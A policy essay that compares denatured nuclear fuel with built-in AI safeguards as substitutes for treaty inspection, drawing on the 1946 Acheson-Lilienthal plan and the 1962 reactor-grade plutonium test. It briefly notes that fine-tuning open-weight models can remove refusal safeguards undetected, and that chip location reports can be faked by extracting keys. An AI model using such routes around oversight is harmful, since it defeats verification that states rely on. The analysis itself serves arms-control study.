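# Technical safeguards as substitutes for inspection in international AI agreements

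## Whether a built-in safeguard can replace an inspector

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would set limits or duties for states in how they develop and use AI systems, and each state would want to know whether the others were complying. Verification is any means by which the parties check on one another. Inspection is verification by people or instruments that a party admits to its sites, records or systems. It includes a visit by an engineer to count the machines in a hall, but not satellite photography, which is another form of verification.

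Governments dislike inspection, and since the beginning of nuclear diplomacy some of their advisers have hoped to need less of it by changing the dangerous thing itself. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, rested partly on the claim that producers could "denature" uranium and plutonium, that is, mix in another isotope of the same element so that the material still served in a reactor but not readily in a bomb. A property of this sort, which hinders misuse without anyone watching, is a built-in safeguard. The AI versions sit in a model that many countries share, or in the chips that run it. (In nuclear usage "safeguards" on its own means nearly the reverse: the accounting and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the IAEA, carries out.)

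### What an AI agreement would have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists rules that states might adopt. A state might have to test its most powerful models regularly for risks to international security, stop developing a model while those risks remain unmanageable, publish how much computing went into training, give other countries access to its best models, or restrict models that specialise in military work. Although these rules differ greatly, checking any of them mostly means finding out which models, data and code a state has really used, so that someone can run tests on them.

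Verification methods for AI are new, and few are ready for use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the one that states could start immediately. International inspectors would visit data centres, count the AI chips and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. These measures would not show what the chips are doing. To check that, inspectors might re-run a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and compare the results.

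Inspectors who visit a data centre come close to what states and companies most want to hide. The data centre holds a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. It also holds users' private data and training methods that competitors would like to see. For AI, the intrusion, meaning what a state must reveal or open up to let others verify its compliance, would therefore be considerable.

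### The trade-off between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman gave a general account of why states refuse inspection. They argued that arms races cost both sides money that a deal would save, and that fear of cheating does not explain the lack of deals, because a state can always prove its good behaviour by letting the other side look.

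In their model one state may arm in secret, and the other may answer with sanctions, an attack or arms of its own. Alternatively the two can strike a deal: the first state stays unarmed, and the second rewards it with better terms. The first state will keep the deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other side spots an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the surplus the deal creates compared with its collapse, which is the most the second state can offer as a reward. W is what the first state can expect once it has the new weapons, V is what it can expect if caught and punished, k is the cost of the effort, and δ is a discount on the future. The left side is the reward a cheat would lose, weighted by the chance of exposure. Success also exposes the cheat, since a newly armed state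 has every reason to reveal its new weapons. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. The smallest τ that satisfies the inequality is the least transparency the deal needs to hold. Coe and Vaynman infer that this minimum rises when a state can arm quickly and when the new weapon would greatly shift the balance of power.

There is also a limit to how much inspection a state will accept. Monitoring that is good enough to expose a weapons programme may reveal other secrets, such as which bases lack defences or how an unrelated missile works, that would help the monitoring state in a war. Past some level of openness, that state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. The monitored state can foresee this and refuses to open up that far. If the most openness it will accept is less than the other state needs to detect cheating, no level of inspection will satisfy both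 sides.

Inspections can expose secrets beyond the weapons they are meant to check. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it meant to resume them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors had to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the Special Security Office, which hid the weapons work and also guarded his life. The United States was then helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the visits, officials in Washington took this as proof of hidden weapons, and the invasion followed in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain's military stocks ran so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and the government feared that inspectors would let France see how little a British guarantee was worth.

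The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place for the 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. Its negotiators later settled for access to one missile factory, where a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. The sensor was still a tool of inspection, but it shows how much a technical device can reduce what a state has to reveal.

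Coe and Vaynman name three things that ease the trade-off: a third party that both sides trust to do the monitoring, better means of monitoring from outside, and more open societies. They do not discuss built-in safeguards, but a footnote comes close. It considers a ban on all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, that the great powers might have adopted between the wars. Such a ban would have slowed the raising of mechanised armies and so reduced the monitoring that a deal required, but every country would have had to give up its cars and lorries. Built-in safeguards attract negotiators because they seem to slow arming while preserving civilian uses, so that uranium can still heat a reactor and an AI model can still answer ordinary questions. In the inequality, a safeguard lowers λ and raises k. If these changes are large enough, the minimum transparency may fall to a level that a state's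 own satellites and spies can provide, without inspectors.

Scher and Thiergart stress that more access can also often make up for technical methods that do not yet exist, so a government willing to open its data centres need not wait for better chips. Better chips could reveal less than a visit would. In their example, a chip that reports its own location could reveal only the general area it is in, whereas a visitor would see the building. However, anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make it report a false location.

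Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety, and the arms races in them account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off in their theory is probably common. The cases do not show that it was always the decisive obstacle. The Soviet Union dropped its objections to inspection in the 1980s largely because its political leaders concluded that the armed forces were hiding waste and incompetence, even though the missiles themselves had not changed. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* states that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before the design of verification matters. A built-in safeguard can therefore help governments that cannot accept the inspection an agreement seems to need, but only if they want one.

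### Open weights, fine-tuning and tamper resistance

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own computers and answers requests over the internet can refuse a request, record who made it, or withdraw the service. It has no such control over copies of an open-weight model, whose trained weights anyone can download, run and alter. In this respect an open-weight model resembles fuel that a supplier has already shipped abroad.

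The usual way to alter such a model is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data. A hospital may fine-tune a model to write discharge letters in its house style, and somebody else may fine-tune the same model to answer questions that its developer trained it to refuse. Tamper resistance is the amount of effort needed to remove a model's safeguards by altering the model. It can be measured in computing time, number of training examples or the skill required.

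The inspection methods that Baker and colleagues describe cover activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Checking smaller uses would mean intruding on modest computer clusters and even consumer hardware, and they leave it out of scope. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model may need only a small fraction of that computing, so these inspections would detect little of this activity. A built-in safeguard would cover uses that inspectors could not easily check, but for the same reason they would not be there to notice if it failed.

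### Warning time

Warning time is the interval between a party's first step to undo a safeguard and its possession of a dangerous capability. A safeguard protects the other parties only if

detection time + response time < warning time

where detection time runs from the first step until somebody notices, and response time from that moment until a countermeasure takes effect. The idea is as old as nuclear control. One criterion in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* was that danger signals should come early enough for other nations, alone or together, to act. The American Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 put the same thought into law. As the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, explained, officials who approve certain transfers of nuclear material must give foremost consideration to whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the other state could turn the material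 into a bomb.

The naval treaties between the two world wars limited battleships without inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so the signatories could rely on spies and newspapers to reveal a violation and still have time to lay down ships of their own. Nobody had designed the treaties to provide this warning time.

Plutonium metal is the opposite case. The IAEA estimates in its 2022 safeguards glossary that a state with everything else prepared could turn it into finished bomb components in seven to ten days, against one to three months for plutonium still inside irradiated reactor fuel. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, considered the seven-to-ten-day estimate reasonable because, by his reckoning, Los Alamos had made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But he noted that the IAEA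 aimed to detect the loss of such material within one month, so detection alone could take three times as long as making the components, before any government had responded. Cochran argued that even a month was far too short for diplomatic pressure to work, and that a week or so was too short for the agency's staff to report to its board and the board to report to the UN Security Council.

The warning time under an AI agreement may shrink while the agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that both pause the development of more capable systems, with one some way ahead. If the follower secretly advances, the leader is exposed until it detects the advance and responds, or until the pause ends if that comes sooner. This period must be shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up. Both countries go on acquiring computing power during the pause, so the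 follower could close the same gap faster each month. Its estimated catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two. If the follower begins to cheat at month 12 and monitors discover it ten months later, they have met a one-year standard that was adequate at signing, but the follower has already overtaken the leader. These estimates come from a calibrated model and are unlikely to be accurate to two decimal places, but the decline is plausible wherever computing power keeps growing.

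Other estimates for AI are months or less. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the fastest construction of a leading-edge data centre so far took about four months, which sets a lower bound for a state that has to build one. A state that already has the building and the chips does not face this delay. If AI systems could automate AI research, the interval might be very short even with little computing, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). A treaty can provide some warning time by requiring notice of withdrawal, and one draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), requires twelve months. This helps only when a state withdraws openly instead of cheating.

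The warning-time rule is stricter than Coe and Vaynman's conditions for a deal. In their model, if monitoring revealed nothing militarily useful, a deal would be possible even between a state that could arm very quickly and a rival that could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the rival would learn of cheating at once and be no worse off than without a deal, and both would have saved the cost of arming until then. An agreement that fails the warning-time rule can therefore still be worth signing. But it leaves the slower side unprotected, and advocates of built-in safeguards have usually claimed that they provide protection.

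A built-in safeguard lengthens the time a party needs to violate an agreement, so an inspector who had to come every week might come every three months. Someone must still notice when a party starts to remove the safeguard, and perhaps nobody will if it is in an open-weight model on a private computer. Removal could then go undetected indefinitely, and a safeguard that takes a month to remove would delay a violation by a month without giving any warning.

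### Four questions for each case

The nuclear and AI cases differ a good deal in their physics and their politics. The same four questions allow a comparison.

1. What inspection did its backers mean the property to replace? Sparing a state a permanent foreign presence in its factories is worth more to negotiators than sparing it a laboratory test on a few samples. Sometimes nobody had proposed any inspection that the property could replace.

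2. How long would undoing it take? The relevant figure is for the most capable party that might want to, usually a government with its own laboratories, and it runs all the way to a usable capability. Removing the safeguard may be only the first step.

3. Who checks the property itself? Someone has to confirm that the uranium has the stated composition, that the model cannot do what its developer says it cannot do, or that the chip matches its published design. If only the supplier can tell, the other parties are trusting the supplier instead of one another. If a foreign expert has to come and look, there is an inspector again, though perhaps one who sees less.

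4. What happened when somebody doubted it? The parties may have added inspectors, demanded a stronger version, or carried on as before. No agreement yet depends on the AI safeguards, so for them the record consists mainly of researchers' attempts to break them and of what developers did next.

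## Denatured uranium and plutonium in the 1946 control plan

In January 1946, the US Secretary of State set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to develop an American policy on the international control of atomic energy. Its members included General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, and the scientist James Conant. The committee took technical advice from a panel of five consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The panel included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory while it developed the bomb, and Charles Thomas, a vice-president of the chemical company Monsanto. The consultants finished in March, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* is mainly their work.

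The consultants thought inspection of national atomic programmes could not work, so they proposed an international authority that would own and run all dangerous atomic activities. They then saw that few governments would accept an authority that ran the whole field. They turned to denatured material because it would let nations operate reactors of their own.

### Why the consultants rejected inspection of national programmes

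The consultants saw problems with a simpler plan that would have left atomic energy to each country, forbidden bombs and sent inspectors to check. Civilian and weapons programmes go through most of the same steps. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US House of Representatives, the consultants concluded that no single checkpoint was reliable enough on its own, so inspectors would have to follow the material from the mine to the finished product and judge the operator's intentions at each stage. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they were watching, in a field that was changing quickly, and the consultants doubted that good scientists would take what amounted to a police job. They also expected Americans to resent a large corps of foreign inspectors at least as much as other nations would.

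The Acheson–Lilienthal Report treated a reactor that generates power and also makes plutonium as the hardest case. It judged that if a nation ran one and promised not to use the plutonium in a bomb, no inspection could give reasonable security. It even predicted that the promise would make things worse, because each government would suspect the others of breaking it and would have a reason to start a secret programme first.

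The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority, which would own the world's uranium and thorium and run the mines, the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that separate uranium. Because only the authority could lawfully mine uranium, a mine that anyone else opened would be a "red light", whatever its owner meant to do with the ore. The consultants thought this manageable because nobody could produce atomic explosives without uranium, and rich deposits of it lie in relatively few places.

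### Safe and dangerous activities

The consultants feared that a complete monopoly would cause resentment, upset American industry and bring back a milder form of the suspicion and deceit they expected from inspection. It might also become a closed bureaucracy with no competent outsiders to challenge it. So they looked for work that could be left to nations and private companies.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report called an activity safe if it was "physically incapable of contributing to the making of atomic weapons", whatever its operators intended and even with very little supervision. An activity was dangerous if, as it stood or after a small alteration, it solved any one of three problems: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning these into a weapon. Uranium mining therefore counted as dangerous, although a state with a mine still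 needs huge plants before it has a bomb.

Denaturing gave the consultants a second reason, besides small scale, to consider an activity safe. They wrote that denatured material would lose nothing essential as reactor fuel, and that nobody could make an effective bomb from it by any known method without first removing the added isotope. Isotopes of one element differ in weight but behave alike chemically, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. Removing the added isotope takes a good deal of engineering skill and a plant of the same general kind as the wartime one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, though smaller.

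The rule that they proposed combines quantity and composition. It assumes throughout that the installation does not itself produce large amounts of bomb material.

| | Too little material for a bomb | Enough material for a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Denatured | Safe | Perhaps safe, with some supervision |
| Not denatured | Perhaps safe, with some supervision | Dangerous |

Hospitals and laboratories that use radioactive tracers would have been safe under any rule, because the amounts are tiny, and small research reactors would have been nearly as safe. A power station needs far more fuel, and one running on ordinary bomb-grade fuel would have belonged to the international authority. Denaturing mattered to the plan chiefly because it could remove the need for international ownership of power stations. It was a substitute for that ownership at least as much as for inspection. It would also have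 reduced the need for inspection, since a national reactor on ordinary fuel would have required the close watch that the consultants thought unworkable.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report is less certain about the science than its rule on denatured material suggests. It calls the idea of a cleverer bomb that could use such material "dubious" and says developing one would take a very major effort. The next paragraph allows that developments "which do not appear to be in principle impossible" might change the situation.

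### Two or three years, and half of the world's atomic power

The consultants had in mind national power reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts. These would burn denatured uranium-235 or plutonium and contain no additional uranium or thorium, from which a reactor can make new bomb material. To prevent anyone from adding these later, the authority might require the builders to make the structure of iron or lead and fix it permanently in place. Its staff would approve the design and perhaps inspect the construction.

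A government that wanted to make bombs with fuel from such a reactor would have to shut it down, remove the radioactive waste products from the fuel, separate the fuel from its denaturant and build plants to make weapons. The consultants estimated that "some two or three years" might pass before it could turn one diverted reactor load into a small number of weapons. They also thought the steps were too spectacular to go unnoticed. For security reasons they could not publish the full basis for their judgements, so readers had to take much of this on trust.

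National reactors could supply only about half of the world's atomic power, because for every kilowatt from a safe national reactor, the authority would have to generate roughly one in the dangerous reactors that made its fuel. This ratio is physically plausible, because a reactor that makes plutonium produces very roughly one new atom of it for each atom it splits, and the new atom later releases about as much energy in a safe reactor as the split one did. The consultants expected the authority to sell the power from its own plants as a by-product, but admitted that it would be awkward for an international body to dispose of vast amounts of electricity inside national economies.

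The Acheson–Lilienthal Report stated that safe operations are possible "only because dangerous ones are being carried out concurrently". It held that no one could design an entire atomic programme that ruled out bombs whatever its operators wanted. Denaturing would work only within an authority that mined the uranium, made the fuel, added the denaturant and owned the result. Because the authority would add the denaturant itself, no country would have to rely on a rival's claims about what was in the fuel.

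### The supervision that remained

The authority would lease the fuel instead of selling it, and the lease would give its staff the right to enter the buildings where nations used it. The consultants thought occasional visits were enough for research reactors. Power reactors were "somewhat less safe", and the authority's engineers would visit them often, mainly to give the operators technical advice. The consultants expected these engineers to learn more than any formal inspector would. Wu notes that the consultants hoped the advice would make the visits less objectionable. It might have, but a government with something to hide would probably have recognized the visits as inspections, and frequent visits by a foreign engineer who knows reactors well are a considerable intrusion.

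Large-scale formal inspection would remain only for raw materials. The authority's geologists would survey the world for uranium and thorium. The consultants hoped that regions could be ruled out one after another, but the authority would keep the right to return to any of them as knowledge improved. Wu adds that, for suspected secret plants, the consultants foresaw a procedure in which the International Court of Justice or a similar body might decide whether there was enough evidence to investigate.

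The consultants insisted that the boundary between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed" and that no agency deserved confidence unless it could keep redrawing that boundary. They therefore wanted the international authority to do research on atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to find any way of using denatured material in a bomb. Whoever vouches for a built-in safeguard has to study how to defeat it, which in 1946 would have required an international body to run a weapons laboratory.

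Redrawing the boundary also raised the question of how the authority could take back what it had licensed. By the time a discovery showed denatured fuel to be dangerous, dozens of countries might have come to depend on it for electricity. The consultants listed this among their unanswered questions and said only that such problems were manageable. It seems harder than that, since the authority would have had to ask governments to shut down or hand over working power stations just when the fuel inside them could be used to make a bomb. The consultants did point out that national power reactors would have to wait some years for the authority to make enough fuel, which left time to study how to supervise them.

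### Objections inside the committee and excitement in the press

When the consultants first presented the plan to Acheson's committee, Conant and Groves objected that it understated the need for inspection and described inspection too negatively. Conant considered free access for inspectors vital. Groves had already told a Senate committee, Time reported, that the world needed inspectors who could "go everywhere" and "nose into everyone's business". Lilienthal agreed to changes, but Wu judges that the tone on inspection stayed negative.

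Some of the enthusiasm for inspection in Washington had little to do with checking compliance. John McCloy, another member of the committee, suggested that the plan might be a way to "alter Russia's closed society". Acheson discouraged the idea. In a letter to the Secretary of War in late March 1946, Groves revived McCloy's idea of using inspections to spy on the Soviet Union, according to the published notes to chapter nine of Gregg Herken's history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. Coe and Vaynman's theory centres on the fear that inspectors will learn more than they were sent to find out, and in this case the fear was well founded. This also supports the consultants' approach, since they had tried to design a plan that gave inspectors as little as possible to look at.

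The State Department published the report on 28 March. *Time* quoted the sentence on denaturing, called it cryptic, and described it as the "heart & soul" of a plan that would distribute "harmless" materials freely. In fact, the consultants had proposed to lease the material under licence, with visits, and had claimed only that it did not "readily" lend itself to explosives. The mistake was easy to make because the technical facts were secret, and journalists and foreign scientists could only guess what the denaturant was and how much of it was needed. Herken reports that members of Congress were baffled even when Oppenheimer explained denaturing to them, and said they wished there were a simpler way to safeguard the peace.

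### The scientists' statement of 9 April 1946

Less than two weeks after publication, Groves consulted the State Department and called together twelve scientists from the bomb project to assess how much safety denaturing provided. They included Hans Bethe, Glenn Seaborg and Luis Alvarez, as well as Oppenheimer and Thomas, who had helped write the original claim. The State Department (1946) released their text on 9 April.

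They first clarified that the consultants had never claimed that control based "solely on denaturing" would be safe, and that such control would not be safe. But denaturing might widen the range of work that the authority could license to nations and make the controls more flexible.

They then estimated how long it would take to undo denaturing. Building separation plants and using them to process enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. If the plants already existed and were ready to run, "some months" would pass before bomb production became significant. They concluded that it would be unwise to count on denaturing for even a year without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed.

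The March and April figures measure slightly different things. The consultants estimated how long it would take to turn one reactor's fuel into a few weapons, while the twelve scientists estimated how long a nation would need to make a larger number. The April statement also covered a nation that already has a separation plant, a case for which the March estimate gives no figure. Warning time therefore depends on whether a state has such a plant, which nobody can learn by examining the fuel. To rely on the safeguard, the other parties need some way to check for separation plants.

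The consultants replied that any separation plant outside the authority's hands would be illegal. The plants at Oak Ridge were enormous and used a great deal of electricity, so the authority could watch for unusual demand for power. They argued that a secret programme from the mine to the bomb was too vast to hide. But a government that held a stock of leased, denatured fuel could skip the mine, the refinery and the reactors that make plutonium, and it would need a smaller separation plant than Oak Ridge. The consultants conceded that the great size of separation plants was "not a law of nature".

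A further problem, which neither text spells out, is that the authority's own separation plants had to stand on some country's territory. The Americans wanted them spread across the world so that no country gained a strategic advantage. Each host country would therefore have had a plant of the type that removes a denaturant. Only the authority's staff and the threat of punishment would have kept its government from using the plant to remove the denaturant in the shorter of the two estimated times.

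The statement also weakened the original claim. For some materials, the scientists wrote, denaturing would not completely preclude a weapon but would "reduce their effectiveness by a large factor". They did not say which materials or how large the factor was. A government content with a much weaker bomb might then need no separation plant, and for that government most of the estimated delay would disappear. Much depended on how weak such a bomb would be, and the United States later gathered evidence on this with a test in 1962.

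Even experts' estimates of this kind need wide margins of error. Wu recounts that in 1945 Conant and his colleague Vannevar Bush thought the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build an atomic bomb, while Groves thought 20 years more likely. The Soviet Union exploded its first device in 1949. Nobody can check the one-to-three-year figure this way, because no state ever received denatured fuel under the plan and then tried to turn it into weapons.

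Oppenheimer at first argued that any attempt to reconvert the material would alert the authority in time for countermeasures. Herken considers denaturing perhaps the weakest element of the plan, and writes that Oppenheimer later acknowledged this. In April, however, the scientists thought it "most probable" that denaturing would play a helpful part within the plan. They said that a precise estimate of its value would require more technical information and more experience with the costs and capabilities of civilian atomic energy.

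### Baruch and the United Nations commission

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the international authority and the division into safe and dangerous work, but he had little confidence in denaturing. Before the commission opened, he said denaturing had inspired false hopes. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said the public seemed to have "overestimated" it as a safety measure and that denatured materials also required suitable safeguards. His plan still let nations lease these materials for research reactors and "to some extent" for power.

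Baruch was more worried about time. He told the commission that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized one of the authority's plants might need only 12 months, and perhaps much less if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance and to bar the five great powers from using their veto to protect a violator. Under the warning-time rule, this amounts to shortening the response, since he did not trust technical obstacles to delay a violator for long.

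Baruch's advisers also wanted to change the plan for international ownership of the mines, on which denaturing depended. One of them, John Hancock, preferred more inspection, because he thought a country that got uranium as a by-product of important mining would never give up ownership. Acheson replied that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard. According to Wu, the two men never settled the point. Both may have been right, in which case neither ownership nor inspection could have won the support of all the states the plan needed.

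The UN Atomic Energy Commission's first report, the *Report to the Security Council* (1946), is dated 31 December of that year. Wu writes that both this report and the second, of September 1947, allowed national work with denatured materials only if denaturing proved technically feasible. This was a large step back from the position of the American consultants, who had been confident enough in denaturing to base their division of the industry on it. It was a reasonable step for delegates who could not see the evidence and whose information on atomic energy came mostly from the United States. The Soviet representative called the findings of the commission's scientific committee "hypothetical and conditional" because the information behind them was limited and incomplete, and on that narrow point his complaint is hard to dismiss.

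Denaturing never became a major issue in the talks. Wu attributes this partly to doubts about it and partly to Soviet opposition to international ownership and inspection, which left little reason to argue over what nations might do with leased fuel. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, said in July 1946 that his country could not accept the American proposals in whole or in part. Ten of the commission's twelve members approved its first report, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. In May 1948 the commission reported that it had reached an impasse, and the General Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949. The outcome is weak evidence of whether a better denaturant would have helped, since the Soviet government had rejected the institution that was to supply it.

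In 1972 Wu described the reliance on denaturing as a technology forecast that 25 years later "remained undemonstrated in practice". Her judgment is fair for the 1946 claim as a whole, which covered both plutonium and uranium, but a little harsh for uranium alone, since by 1972 power reactors in several countries were running on uranium too dilute for a bomb.

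## Reactor-grade plutonium and the test of the denaturing claim

The 1946 plan failed, but the belief that some plutonium is unfit for bombs persisted. By the 1970s, advocates of plutonium as a commercial fuel were applying this belief to the plutonium that builds up in the fuel of ordinary power stations, which nobody had deliberately denatured. Reprocessing plants can extract this plutonium chemically from the used fuel, and reactors can then burn it. If it could not be used to make a bomb, governments could trade it, and the plants that extract it, with little inspection. But the United States had evidence from a 1962 nuclear test that this plutonium could make a bomb, and kept the test secret until 1977.

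### Why power stations produce poor bomb material

A reactor makes plutonium when uranium in its fuel absorbs neutrons. Bomb-makers want plutonium-239, the isotope that forms first. If the fuel stays in the reactor, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs more neutrons and turns into plutonium-240 and heavier isotopes. A military operator therefore takes the fuel out early, while a power company leaves it in much longer to generate electricity efficiently. American officials now call plutonium weapon-grade if less than 7 per cent of it is plutonium-240, fuel-grade from 7 per cent to just under 19, and reactor-grade from 19 per cent upwards.

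Plutonium-240 atoms often split spontaneously and release neutrons. In a bomb, these neutrons can start the chain reaction too soon, so the device blows itself apart before releasing most of its energy. Plutonium from power stations also gives off more heat and radiation than weapons-grade plutonium, which makes it harder to handle and store.

The defence analyst Jones (2018), in *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons*, traces the idea of denaturing to 1944, when scientists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from reactors contained too much plutonium-240 for the bomb design they were pursuing. They had to switch to another design, which worked the following year. The episode supported the hope that an isotope could spoil plutonium for bombs, but it also showed that a better design could overcome the problem. Outsiders could not examine the reasoning behind the claim until 1961, when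 the government made the difficulty with plutonium-240 public in a history of the wartime laboratory.

The denaturing claim was also applied to commercial plutonium without the international authority that was meant to back it up. A country with its own reprocessing plant would own its plutonium, and no international body was researching explosives to check whether the claim still held.

### The test in Nevada

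The Department of Energy (1994), in *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*, confirmed that in 1962 the United States successfully exploded an underground device containing reactor-grade plutonium instead of weapon-grade. The test was meant to find out whether such plutonium could be used in a nuclear explosive. Britain had supplied the plutonium under a 1958 defence agreement, and the yield was less than 20 kilotons. The government declassified the fact of the test in July 1977 and released the upper limit on its yield in 1994.

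The US government still withholds the test's exact yield, the amount of plutonium and its isotopic composition, and it has not said which explosion it was. Jones counted 36 American tests in 1962 that fit the published description. The upper limit of 20 kilotons is not very informative, since it would cover both a bomb slightly stronger than the one that destroyed Hiroshima and one with a small fraction of its force.

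The department says it withheld the details because they would be useful to governments seeking nuclear weapons. This is a difficulty for anyone who has to vouch for a denaturant, because precise measurements of how well it spoils a bomb would let other countries judge the safeguard but would also help a weapons designer defeat it.

The department says it bases its conclusion that weapons can be made from reactor-grade plutonium on the 1962 explosion, the records of its other tests, and its ability to predict how weapons perform. Together these support the conclusion better than one low-yield test could, but outsiders cannot check the records of the other tests either.

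### Reprocessing plants for export

Before the disclosure, the trade in plutonium technology grew quickly. The United States published extensive data on reprocessing in the 1950s and 1960s, and an American company helped India build a reprocessing plant, which had produced plutonium metal by 1965. Japan bought a plant from France in 1971. France agreed in 1974 to sell one to Pakistan, and a year later West Germany included one in a nuclear deal with Brazil.

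According to Jones, the Germans defended the Brazilian sale by claiming that weapon-grade plutonium could contain no more than 2 per cent plutonium-240. That limit had applied to American weapon plutonium only until 1949, and it has been 6 per cent since 1959. The American government could have corrected the Germans but said nothing in public, presumably because it regarded the facts as secret. The main exception to this silence was J. Carson Mark, head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, who warned in 1970 that the harmlessness of reactor-grade plutonium had been "dangerously exaggerated". Readers could not check his claim because the test that supported it was classified.

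Victor Gilinsky, a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, complained that people who wanted to exempt plutonium from strict controls had revived an "old notion". *Technology Review* reprinted his speech, given at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in February 1977, and Edwards's *Findings on Plutonium* (1998) gives excerpts. He also blamed officials for assuming that a country would need a long and costly programme to turn separated plutonium into bombs, and that existing inspections would give early warning. As a result, he argued, a country could come very close to having nuclear weapons without breaking any agreement.

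Jones thinks the belief in denatured plutonium made the material much easier for countries without nuclear weapons to obtain, but some of his evidence suggests that the belief had limited influence. In the same decades the United States exported large quantities of highly enriched uranium, which nobody claimed was denatured. Exporters who were careless with a material they knew to be dangerous might have been nearly as careless with plutonium even if they had known it was dangerous too. France had nuclear weapons and hardly needed American secrets to judge what Pakistan might do with a reprocessing plant. The belief probably mattered more in countries such as West Germany, which had no weapons laboratories.

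### How the secret came out

In September 1976 a research team that included Jones and was led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter found two declassified memoranda from 1945. According to the memoranda, the Nagasaki bomb could be expected to yield about one kiloton if a stray neutron set it off at the worst possible moment. Jones estimates that such an explosion would be lethal over about 30 per cent of the area that the Hiroshima bomb affected. Plutonium-240 could therefore make a bomb of that type weaker and less predictable, but could not make it harmless.

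The Energy Research and Development Administration, the forerunner of the Department of Energy, learned that Wohlstetter was about to publish and at first wanted to reclassify the memoranda. When this proved impossible, it decided to act before he did. In mid-November Mark and Robert Selden, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, gave a series of briefings, and Selden called the concept of denatured plutonium "fallacious" on his final slide. The government disclosed the test itself the following July, fifteen years after it took place.

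During those fifteen years the denaturing claim kept circulating, although the government that first published it had strong evidence against it. Because that evidence was secret, others lacked the usual way of finding out that the claim was false. Buyers and sellers of reprocessing plants had no reason to suspect that a relevant experiment existed, and a country without a bomb programme could not have repeated it. The government spoke publicly only after outsiders had found documents that it could no longer withdraw.

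The news also undercut the April 1946 scientists' estimate that undoing denaturing would take one to three years. If reactor-grade plutonium works in a bomb as it is, there is no denaturant to remove, and the warning time is no longer than for any other separated plutonium. Wohlstetter wrote that safeguards could not give timely warning for material "only a few hours away from a bomb". The IAEA's estimate for plutonium metal is much longer, at seven to ten days, but still far less than a year.

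### The change in American policy

The United States turned against commercial plutonium while these facts were coming out. In late October 1976 President Ford announced that reprocessing should not go ahead until the world could control the risk that it would spread nuclear weapons. The 1977 Ford/Mitre report, by a group of American experts, described the spread of weapons as by far the most serious danger of nuclear power, and the risks of reprocessing as a strong argument against introducing it. President Carter, who took office in January 1977, ended commercial reprocessing at home and tried to persuade other countries to give it up.

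Jones credits the analysis by Wohlstetter's team with this change of policy. The analysis probably contributed, but Ford's announcement came before the November briefings, and Carter had declared his policy by April 1977, three months before the government disclosed the test. Gilinsky gave much of the credit to India's 1974 nuclear explosion, which had made the public look closely at nuclear exports for the first time. The disclosures may have mattered more in arguments with other governments. Jones says they helped increase the pressure on West Germany and France, which never completed the sales to Brazil and Pakistan.

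Wohlstetter's team also pointed out that banning national reprocessing plants would not be enough if countries continued to import plutonium fuel. One reload for a single reactor can contain more than 700 kilograms of plutonium, enough for over a hundred weapons, and a government could extract it quickly. This was a reason not to ship the fuel, which had previously seemed safe to ship.

Some officials and industry leaders still held the old view. In 1993 a British minister, Lady Chalker, assured the House of Lords that reactor-grade plutonium was "not suitable" for weapons, but the Foreign Office withdrew the statement ten days later. The same year a director of Tokyo Electric Power compared making a bomb from civil plutonium to building an aeroplane out of iron.

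### DeVolpi's objections

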